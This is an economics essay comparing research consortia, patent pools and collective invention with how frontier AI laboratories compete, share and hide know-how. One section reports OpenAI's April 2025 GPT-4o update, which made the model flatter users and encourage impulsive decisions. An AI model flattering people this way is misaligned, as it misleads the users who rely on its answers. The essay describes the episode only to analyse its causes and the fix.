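Unlike the Human Genome Project's data rules and the Bell decree, Sematech required competitors to pay for research together. Fourteen American semiconductor companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded the consortium in 1987 because they were losing ground to Japanese producers. Its budget was about $200 million a year, roughly half of it from the US government. Members contributed 1 per cent of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and sent engineers to a shared facility in Texas.

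Sematech worked on manufacturing and did not design or sell chips. For example, it bought and tested new production equipment and told members what it learned, so that they did not each have to run the same tests. Members still competed on products and could do as much of their own research as they liked.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two explanations of what such a consortium does. It might commit companies to pay for research they would otherwise leave to their rivals, which should raise their total spending. Or it might let them share work they were all doing anyway, so they could spend less and learn just as much. A government subsidy makes sense only under the first explanation, because under the second, companies would have every reason to share without one.

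To find out which was closer to the truth, Irwin and Klenow compared the research spending of 71 semiconductor companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for each company's age, past spending and other lasting differences. They found that Sematech membership reduced research spending by 1 to 1.8 per cent of sales. This came to about $300 million a year for the members in their sample, or roughly an eighth of what they would otherwise have spent. The members' research spending already included their contributions to Sematech, so total research spending fell even after adding the government's $100 million.

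The fall in spending fits the sharing explanation, but it does not show that members learned as much as before. Spending would also fall if spillovers were low and the partners competed less hard in research, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. Irwin and Klenow could not use productivity to tell the two explanations apart because it varied too much from year to year. Members' profits rose relative to other companies' profits, but either efficient research or weaker rivalry could explain that.

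The sample also included only 6 of the 14 members, and companies had chosen whether to join. The study compares members with non-members, so it would miss any effect Sematech had on both. Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 members, and 5 replied. Three said Sematech had not changed their research spending, and two said it had let them spend less. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, while paying about $17 million a year. American chipmakers recovered in this period, but the dollar had also fallen, a trade agreement had restrained Japanese competition and demand had shifted towards microprocessors.

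Sharing costs created disputes about what to research. Sematech spent less than $30 million on projects with equipment makers in 1989, but by 1991 these projects took more than half its budget. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had moved away from developing processes for advanced chips. Smaller companies objected that they could not afford the minimum fee or spare their best engineers, and that larger members would set the agenda anyway.

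*When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2000), by Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara, uses patents to measure what companies gained from government-sponsored research consortia in Japan. The consortia were more productive when they worked on basic research and when members could learn more from one another. They seemed somewhat less productive when members competed closely in the same products.

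The United States coordinated research on a much larger scale during the Second World War. The Office of Scientific Research and Development chose military and medical problems and paid companies and universities to work on them. The results included better radar and methods for mass-producing penicillin. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) traced the inventions the office funded and compared places and technical fields that received more of this work with those that received less. The places with more of it continued to patent more until at least the 1970s and gained more high-technology companies and jobs.

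This evidence supports large public investment more than pooling. The Office both coordinated the research and paid for it on a scale that no company would have matched, and the study does not separate the two effects. The Office also placed the work where there were already capable scientists, although the comparison with earlier patenting partly accounts for this. Separate teams often worked on related problems and reported to the same funder, rather than being merged into one organisation.

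### The sewing-machine pool and Cornwall's steam engines

Sharing can also work badly when participants use it to protect a joint position. In the early 1850s, American sewing-machine makers were suing one another because no company owned all the patents needed to make a good machine. In 1856 Elias Howe and three manufacturers, including Singer, put their patents into a pool, the Sewing Machine Combination, which lasted until 1877. Members could use all the pooled patents, and outsiders paid for a licence.

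*Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser, 2010) found that patenting fell while the sewing machine pool existed, especially among its members, even though ending the lawsuits and making it easier to get a licence should have encouraged innovation. The machines' speed, measured in stitches per minute, also improved more slowly during the pool and picked up again after it ended. This suggests that patenting didn't fall merely because companies no longer needed patents for protection in court.

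One possible reason is that an inventor outside the pool had to face all its members at once. Members had less to gain from an improvement if the others could use it too. The evidence comes from a single industry, and other events, such as the American Civil War, may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that companies can keep selling competing products after losing much of their reason to improve them.

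Engineers in Cornwall had the opposite experience. Cornish mines used steam engines to pump out water, and coal was expensive because it had to come by sea. James Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton enforced Watt's patent on the engine until it expired in 1800, and sued local engineers who built their own versions. From 1811, a monthly report commissioned by mine managers, later known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, published each engine's design and how much water it lifted per bushel of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2004) reports that the engines' average fuel efficiency roughly tripled by the 1840s and that few of the engineers took out patents. Richard Trevithick, for example, did not patent the high-pressure engine he built there in 1812.

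Robert Allen's *Collective Invention* (1983) had earlier found the same behaviour among ironmakers in Cleveland, in north-east England. Companies told one another how their blast furnaces performed, so each new furnace could be built a little taller or run a little hotter than the last successful one. They learned from one another's experiments without a joint research project.

Cornish engineers shared their results but remained rivals. The monthly report also advertised their work, because mine owners could see whose engines burned the least coal and hire that engineer. The owners had little reason for secrecy, since a neighbour's cheaper pumping did not take away their customers, and many investors owned shares in several mines. The two historical studies show that inventors will sometimes publish valuable knowledge voluntarily if it earns them work and does their employers little harm,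 but neither can show how quickly engines or furnaces would have improved under patents or secrecy.

### Faster and worse protein structures

Patents, papers and fuel efficiency measure how much people invented, but competition could also affect how carefully they worked. *Race to the Bottom*, by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, studies this in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so each team has to decide whether to keep improving its work or publish before another team does.

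This field is unusually easy to measure because scientists deposit their structures in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein used what was already known about each protein to predict how much attention its structure would attract. They measured competition by the number of teams working on the same protein, as shown by their later deposits. They measured speed by the time between collecting the experimental data and depositing the structure. For quality, they used standard technical measures that do not depend on other scientists' opinions of the work, such as how fine the detail is and how well the proposed structure fits the data.

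More promising proteins attracted more competition, and teams finished their structures faster but at lower quality. Promising proteins might just be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded consortia, whose scientists had less to gain from publishing first. If difficulty explained the lower quality, the consortia's work on promising proteins should have suffered just as much. It suffered less, which suggests that racing caused much of the decline in quality.

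Scientists appear to rush even though second place is still valuable. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race received about a fifth fewer citations than the winners, and most still published their results. A contest with a much larger prize for the winner could produce more haste. But a company whose customers can see a defect may lose more by rushing than a scientist does.

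### How far the comparisons fit frontier AI

Research on frontier AI is cumulative, like earlier research in genetics and steam engineering, so restrictions on knowledge probably slow down other people's work. AI laboratories rely more on secrecy than on patents. Secrecy can be more restrictive than Celera's contracts, which let researchers read its sequences, because nobody outside a laboratory can read an unpublished training method. An order to license patents, like the one imposed on Bell, would not reveal that method. Even willing partners may need more than documents to share knowledge, since Sematech's members reported that it spread most easily when engineers from different companies worked together.

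Timing also differs, because a gene sequence stays useful for decades, whereas leading AI models have typically held first place for weeks. An AI laboratory could keep its methods secret for Celera's two years and release them when they were mostly out of date. To make much difference at the frontier, laboratories would have to share almost as quickly as the Human Genome Project did.

Training a frontier model is expensive, so a consortium like Sematech could save more money by avoiding duplicated work, but fewer people could use the knowledge it shared. Start-ups and individual inventors gained most from Bell's patents, and few such inventors or firms today could afford a frontier training run even if they knew how to do it. They would probably gain more from access to the models. Bell's telephone business suggests a further obstacle, because a newcomer with good methods still needs computing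 power and customers, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon supply much of the computing power while developing their own models.

Sematech and Cornwall may be better precedents for sharing AI tools than for sharing training methods. Chipmakers cooperated on production equipment and competed on chips, and Cornish mines did not compete for customers through their pumps. AI laboratories might likewise cooperate on tools for testing models or running data centres more efficiently, but they compete on training methods. A laboratory would have less reason to invent new methods if every rival could use them immediately, and the sewing-machine pool may have discouraged invention in this way.

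None of these cases involved competitors agreeing to slow their research so that others would be safer. The studies mostly treat fewer papers, patents or improvements as a loss, so they can help estimate how much a slowdown would reduce innovation, but not what harm it would prevent. Hill and Stein come closest to measuring the benefit of taking more time. In their field, though, a carelessly determined structure usually misleads other scientists, who can check it against the deposited data and redo the work.

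## Which capabilities does each arrangement reward?

Rivalry and pooling also affect which capabilities laboratories pursue. Laboratories cannot observe what a new capability would be worth to society, so they rely on signals such as sales, ratings and investors' offers. A publicly funded project has little revenue to guide it and must choose its aims some other way.

### Easy projects and profitable ones

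Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, give two reasons why competing companies may choose the wrong research. One is that they race to easy projects. Suppose two laboratories can each work on one project. An easy project is worth 40, and either laboratory would certainly finish it. A hard project is worth 100 but has only a 15 per cent chance of success. If both choose the easy project, each is equally likely to finish first and expects to earn 20. A laboratory that switched to the hard project would expect to earn 15, so neither switches. Together they produce 40, but they would produce an expected 55 if each took a different project.

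The other reason is that a company cares about how much of an invention's value it can keep. For example, a method that helps models express uncertainty might be worth 100 to society but only 10 to its inventor, because rivals would copy it. A feature that ties customers to one company's service might be worth 30 to society but 25 to the company, so the company would build the feature instead. The same incentive can also push companies towards difficult inventions, if those are harder to copy. Under this theory, markets can therefore be either too cautious or too ambitious.

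Larger rewards can increase the amount of research while steering it towards worse projects. In *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied drug development during the Covid-19 pandemic, comparing vaccines with treatments, and new compounds with repurposed drugs. They argue that high payoffs attracted more companies, and that the extra competition shifted effort towards less promising inventions that were quicker to finish.

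The two laboratories in the example could solve their problem by agreeing to split the projects, and they could also tell each other what had failed. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) points out that companies keep their dead ends secret because they gain when a competitor wastes time on them.

But a joint body would still have to know which projects were worth doing. Bryan and Lemus find that a policy can correct the direction of research only if it takes account of inventions that companies could have made but did not. Patents and prizes reward inventions that somebody has made, and according to their abstract as quoted on Marginal Revolution (2017), such policies may leave society worse off than doing nothing. A committee of laboratories or officials would also need information about the inventions that were not made.

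### Winning the leaderboard

Customers find it hard to judge a model until they have used it for some time, so they rely heavily on public rankings. These rankings also influence which research gets funding. One of the best known is Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the site let a few developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025, while academic laboratories had none.

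Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. At that precision, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The inflation would be smaller for well-known models, because they attract more votes and their scores are more precise, but it could still matter because the leading laboratories' ratings are close.

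When the versions differ, a developer can also pick the one voters like best. Two versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, though they had looked about equally good in internal tests.

Developers can also train models specifically to do well on the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of the site's data in a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent, the win rate on a test designed to resemble the site rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but performance on other tasks hardly improved. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30 per cent.

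Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, a laboratory that competes on the same leaderboard. Their simulations are less convincing than their experiments, because they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. They show that developers put part of their effort into pleasing voters on one website, but not that the leading models are poor.

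Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and limit each developer to, say, three private versions at a time. If only one laboratory disclosed its bad scores, it would fall in the ranking. The organisers could solve this small collective-action problem with a rule that applies to every laboratory.

Rankings change when customers' demands change. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes how a testing company dropped academic tests that most leading models now pass and added harder business tasks in their place. This probably brings laboratories' efforts closer to what companies will pay for, though not necessarily to what people without much money need.

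### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, an automated system scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the company's written rules. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believes that the new signal, along with other changes, weakened the main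 signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had set up a test for flattery. The company chose the users' ratings over the testers' impressions and released the update. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's written rules for the model prohibited sycophancy.

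OpenAI corrected the model quickly. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to test for flattery before future releases and to block a release over bad behaviour even if users rated the model well.

Both sides can cite this case. OpenAI gave users what they rewarded, and it was bad for some of them. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). But it had a strong commercial reason to fix a fault that millions of people could see and mock. A milder form of flattery that kept people subscribing might never have caused an outcry, and a laboratory that tracks how often users return would have little reason to look for it.

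### Models that help build models

Laboratories also use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. In Bryan and Lemus's terms, this research ability is unusually attractive because a laboratory can keep most of its value. It can use a better research assistant internally for months before selling it, and each improvement may speed up the next. The hope of a permanent lead also makes the ability more attractive.

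Customers want some of the same skills, since a model that can debug a company's website can also debug training software. Commercial demand pays for part of this work, so it is hard to tell how much of it a laboratory would do for its own purposes alone.

In 2026, laboratories published their own figures on how much of their research AI now does, and outsiders cannot easily check them. A model can write a large share of the code while people still choose the experiments and interpret the results. Reporting rapid automation may also impress investors. The figures are therefore better evidence of what laboratories are trying to achieve than of how much faster their research has become.

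### BLOOM and Apertus

Public and academic projects have usually aimed at openness and at languages that companies neglect. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, released BLOOM in July 2022. The researchers trained it in 46 human languages on a French public supercomputer, and published the model and its code. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was almost the same size but was trained mostly on English text, and users could access it only through OpenAI's service.

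A common rule of thumb is that training takes six computing operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. By that estimate, training BLOOM took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than GPT-3 but only about 15 per cent as many as PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022. BLOOM was weaker in English than the best commercial models of 2022, and it was first released without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

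Switzerland's Apertus, a more recent attempt, was built by two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released in September 2025. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) say their two main aims were to respect the rights of people whose text they used and to serve more languages. They trained the model on text in 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of the data was not in English. They removed the pages of websites that had asked AI companies not to collect them, even from copies made before the request. They also published the training data, the training code and intermediate versions of the model, whereas companies that release open-weight models usually keep their data private.

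For controversial questions, the Apertus team wrote a charter of 11 principles, including preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy, instead of relying on users' ratings. Qwen3-32B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, scored answers from 1 to 9 on how well they followed the charter. Training then favoured the higher-scoring answers, so this method would not reward flattery just because users enjoyed it. In a survey, an average of 97 per cent of those who took a side agreed with each principle. However, most people agree with principles this broad, and the difficult decisions are about how to apply them. The team left those decisions to Qwen3-32B.

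Hernández-Cano and colleagues also compared Apertus with other models. The table shows percentage scores for the larger version of Apertus and three of its competitors. Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are commercial open-weight models from late 2024. OLMo 2, from March 2025, comes from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and is as open as Apertus but focuses on English.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
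|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Difficult mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Common sense in 31 languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

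Apertus did best at common sense in many languages. It was also better than Llama at translating Romansh, the least spoken of Switzerland's four official languages. Its translations from one written form of Romansh into German scored 44.7 on a standard measure of similarity to a human translation, compared with 35.6 for Llama's.

Apertus was far behind the best closed models. It scored 30.6 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four answer choices each, which is not much better than guessing. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported about 85 per cent for GPT-5 on a selected subset of these questions.

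### Budget or governance?

Apertus's main training run took about 6 million chip-hours. Assuming a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $12 million to $18 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs.

But computing power for the main training run does not explain the gap between Apertus and Llama, which has the same number of parameters and was trained on a similar amount of text. The Apertus run took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about one and a half times Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2 Thinking and the two other Chinese models from late 2025. Those models were much closer to the frontier than Apertus.

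OLMo 2 is just as open as Apertus and beat it at general knowledge and mathematics with less than half the parameters, so openness does not explain the gap either. OLMo 2 did worse on both multilingual tests, so the choice of languages probably accounts for part of the difference. Another part comes from later training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most of the other models had gone through reinforcement learning, which improves mathematics and coding by rewarding answers that a program can check, but Apertus had not yet.

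Apertus was the first training run of its size on the Swiss supercomputer, and its engineers had to fix faulty drivers and slow storage along the way. A company that has trained many models has already solved such problems and can pay for more experiments before the main run. The effects of budget and governance are hard to separate here, because a company can use revenue from one successful model to help pay for the next, while a public project needs another grant. A state could provide far more money, as supporters of a joint frontier project propose, but neither BLOOM nor Apertus shows what such a project would build.

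The next version of Apertus was more like a commercial product. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, which can interpret images, reason before answering, use software tools and handle inputs four times as long as the original could. The developers trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens, adding about 13 per cent to the original's training. They released Apertus 1.5 before publishing benchmark results, so its progress was hard to judge at the time.

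Its documentation may have become less thorough. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* grades the public summary of its training data C and C+, with almost no marks for describing text collected from websites. AIAL had given the first version A and A+. These grades cover only the summary, not the model or the data, which the team still says are open.

### What customers can tell a laboratory

Supporters of the market argue that demand reveals what people find useful, which planners have to guess. Results on the Swiss knowledge test support this argument. The Apertus team designed the test and cared more about the subject than any American or Chinese company did, but Llama and Qwen both scored higher than Apertus. Companies that built generally capable models for a mass market served Swiss users well almost by accident. Romansh is a counterexample, since a deliberate effort produced better translations than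 a general model of the same size.

Business customers also pay for reliability. A company that uses a model to process invoices loses money whenever the model invents a figure, and it can switch suppliers. AA-Omniscience, a test in Artificial Analysis's current index, deducts points for wrong answers, so a model scores higher by declining to answer than by guessing. Demand for reliability gives laboratories a reason to reduce errors that their customers can detect, but not errors that harm other people.

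Public models also have to satisfy users. Swissinfo's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr* reports that some people called Apertus unusable within weeks of its release. A year later it had passed four million downloads, but the head of its user community knew of only about 70 outside deployments. He said its purpose was to give others a base to adapt, not to compete with ChatGPT. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how a local company adapted the smaller Apertus model to translate documents for the canton of Ticino.

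The Apertus researchers have since sought the kind of information companies get from customers. In September 2026 they arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an AI assistant made by the Swiss company Proton, as Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports. They will have to decide, as OpenAI did, how much weight to give users' preferences.

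## How does knowledge of how to build frontier models spread or stay secret?

The leading companies, unlike the Apertus team, publish little about how they build their models, yet other developers usually match those models within months. How long a method stays secret affects both how much a laboratory earns from discovering it and how much rivals would gain by pooling what they know.

### Rewards for publishing and rewards for secrecy

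*The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* (David, 2003) explains why science rewards whoever publishes a finding first. A research paper that repeats an earlier one is worth far less than the original, whereas a mine owner pays about the same for the second tonne of coal as for the first. Universities pay researchers a basic salary, because even good research often fails, and add promotions, grants and prizes for being first. This encourages scientists to disclose results quickly, because those who hide a result may lose the credit to someone else.

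Companies reward research differently from universities. Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), argue that the rules of open science suit the long-term growth of knowledge but are quite unsuited to making the most money from it. A company profits from an invention as long as competitors cannot copy it, which requires a patent or secrecy. A researcher could therefore have good reason to publish an experiment when working at a university but keep it secret when working at a company.

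Dasgupta and David wanted open science and commercial research to coexist, and thought that university and industrial researchers both benefit from working side by side under different rules. But commercial research does not pay for open science, which needs public money and may be more fragile than people assume.

Competition for credit can also make scientists secretive. *For Money or Glory?*, a study of academic researchers, attributes growing secrecy to a combination of commercial ties and scientific competition, so a publicly funded AI project would not automatically be open.

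### From the transformer to the six-month embargo

Corporate AI laboratories used to combine the two systems by paying company salaries and letting researchers publish. This helped with recruitment, because scientists tend to accept lower pay in exchange for the freedom to publish. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model the following year.

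OpenAI's papers became less informative as its models became more valuable. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for almost nine months because it feared misuse, but it explained how it had built the model. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mixture of training data. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, along with the hardware, the amount of computing and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons.

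Google DeepMind became more secretive too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had begun vetting papers more strictly to protect its lead. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

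DeepMind answered that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain, after which teams working on Gemini products had more access to resources than research teams did. The reports do not give the number of papers DeepMind delayed or dropped, so the size of the effect is unclear.

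Leading models have typically held first place on Epoch AI's index for only weeks, so by the time a paper comes out after a six-month embargo, the model built with its method has probably been overtaken. The paper may still be useful to a university or start-up that could not have worked out the method itself.

### What thirteen companies disclose

The most systematic measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have published since 2023. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, each worth one point. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much computing power the final training run used.

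Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people separately scored every indicator and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

The final average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Companies were most secretive about training data, the computing used for training, how people use their models and what effects the models have. On average they earned 9.2 of the 34 points for the resources and methods used to build a model, compared with 13.8 of 30 for the model itself and 17.8 of 36 for its distribution and use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for resources and methods.

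The fall from 58 to 40.69 probably exaggerates how much companies changed. Only 9 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the rest became stricter. Half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024, when companies revealed a good deal of new information in theirs. But Wan and colleagues also found clear cases of companies disclosing less. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

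A company can score low for reasons other than protecting its knowledge of how to build better models. Knowing how much water a training run used, for example, would not help a competitor build a better model. Companies may hide their data sources partly because disclosure exposes them to lawsuits. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

A company's customers seem to have some effect on how much it discloses. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing their resources and methods. IBM scored 95 overall, the highest score in the index's history. But the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, do not make the most capable models, so they probably have fewer secrets that rivals would want. Wan and colleagues do not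 expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics.

Developers can publish a model's parameters without publishing how they made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30 points.

### How know-how gets out

Some knowledge spreads as soon as a laboratory releases a model. David points out that knowing something can be done is an important step towards finding out how. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it hid most of the model's reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, but everyone could see that having a model work through problems at length before answering was effective.

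Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, with a paper explaining how it had trained the model through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek may have been working on such a model before it saw o1, so the delay does not show how much it learned from OpenAI.

Know-how spreads through several other channels, and laboratories have much less control over some than others.

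| Channel | Who controls it | How quickly it works |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's own papers | The laboratory | After six months or more if there is an embargo |
| Staff moves | The employee and the new employer | Within weeks or months of a resignation |
| Papers by open-weight developers | The developer | Often on the day of a model's release |
| Distillation | The copier, unless the original developer detects and blocks it | From the day customers can use the model |
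| Theft | The thief, unless security stops it | Possibly before release |

Employees who change jobs may not take documents with them, but they remember what worked and which experiments failed, and companies rarely publish the failures. California, where many of the laboratories are based, does not enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

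Secrecy can make people leave, and ITdaily reports that some scientists left DeepMind because of its publication policy. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes further prominent departures in a year when DeepMind also had model delays and a public dispute with staff over defence contracts. It is hard to tell how much useful knowledge these people took with them.

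Open-weight developers have other reasons to publish, such as attracting users and recruits. Their papers help the leaders as well as other followers. OpenAI could read DeepSeek's account of R1 the day it appeared, but had not published a comparable account of how it trained o1.

Developers can copy a strong model's abilities through distillation, without a published paper or a former employee. They send the model many questions, keep the good answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek tested this openly by training a smaller model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own model, R1. The smaller model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, solved only 47 per cent.

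A developer that distills another company's model still needs a capable model to start from, and it learns what good answers look like rather than how the original developer trained its model to produce them. A laboratory can forbid distillation in its terms of service, hide its model's reasoning and close suspicious accounts, but it still has to show customers the answers they pay for. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even if the accusation is correct, the number of exchanges does not measure how much the companies' models improved.

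Theft can transfer knowledge that would never appear in a paper or an answer. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about its AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022. US prosecutors charged him almost two years later, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Someone who stole a model's parameters could run that model without knowing how to build the next one, but files like the ones Ding took can help someone build their own systems.

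### Four months behind

These channels all affect how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that the delay averaged four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which no model was clearly better. A model counted as clearly better if the open-weight one came out ahead in fewer than 5 per cent of repeated calculations on resampled test results. The average delay rises to six months if the open-weight model must have a higher estimated score than the closed one.

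The average gap on the index was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, put the delay at three months and the gap at about 7 points, so followers have not been catching up.

The true delay may be longer than Epoch AI's figure. Leading laboratories do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also applies to Epoch AI's figure, the delay would be nearly eight months.

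On another index, GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model in June 2026, matched what GPT-5.4 had achieved 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). It scored 51, while the best closed model scored 60. Customers may not always need the higher-scoring model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic (multi-step, autonomous) tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

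A short delay between leaders and followers suggests that spillovers are large but does not measure them, because followers also make their own discoveries and buy similar chips. The amount of computing followers use is somewhat better evidence. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about 9 per cent of the training computing, by Epoch AI's estimates. Moonshot must have had much more efficient methods, whether it invented them, read about them or copied GPT-5's answers. The comparison is rough, however, because Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

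The gap also shows that leaks do not make the laboratories equal. If all know-how spread immediately, they would differ only in computing, data and skill. Secrecy may give a leader an advantage of only several months, but that is long enough to win customers. The more know-how leaks, the stronger the theoretical case for joint research.

### The case for pooling and the case against

Supporters of pooling want to cut duplicated work, including repeats of failures that nobody has published. David adds that openness lets others check a finding sooner and brings it to people with skills or equipment that its discoverer lacks. Laboratories would have to share widely to reach such people. An exchange among five leading companies would save those companies money but give universities and start-ups nothing.

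Sharing can also remove the incentive to make a discovery. Suppose a training method costs $150 million to develop and earns the laboratory an extra $50 million a month until rivals have it. With a four-month lead, it earns $200 million and is worth developing. If the laboratory had to share it after one month, it would earn only $50 million, so the laboratory would not fund the research. Three laboratories could split the cost equally, but this would be worthwhile only if each gained more than $50 million from an improvement its rivals also had.

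A secret is harder to protect when more organisations know it. If each of four laboratories has a 5 per cent chance per year of having a method stolen, and these risks are independent, a method known to all four has an 18.5 per cent chance per year of being stolen from at least one. Strict shared security rules could lower that figure, but the least careful laboratory would still be the easiest target.

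People who fear powerful AI disagree about whether pooling knowledge would speed up the race. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, written after GPT-4 came out, praises DeepMind for not making its capability work look exciting. It recommends that anyone who insists on doing such research do it where it will stay private, to avoid feeding an arms race. Gan's racing model implied that sharing would slow everyone down.

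Gan's result depends on complete and immediate publication, so these positions conflict less than they seem to. Partial sharing might be worse than either full publication or full secrecy, because each laboratory would work faster using the others' older methods while keeping enough new ones secret to make racing worthwhile.

### What to share and what to keep

The case for disclosure is strongest for basic facts about what went into a model. Rivals gain little from knowing how much energy or computing a training run used, and Epoch AI already estimates the computing for many models from outside the companies. The case is less clear-cut for training data, but a company could name its main sources without revealing how it filters and mixes them, which is probably the more valuable information.

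General findings about why training works, and records of what failed, are also worth sharing. They resemble the open science that Dasgupta and David describe, because many people can build on them and a company has trouble keeping the benefit to itself. Credit for being first would reward some of this work, but failed experiments rarely earn credit, so laboratories or governments would have to pay for reporting them.

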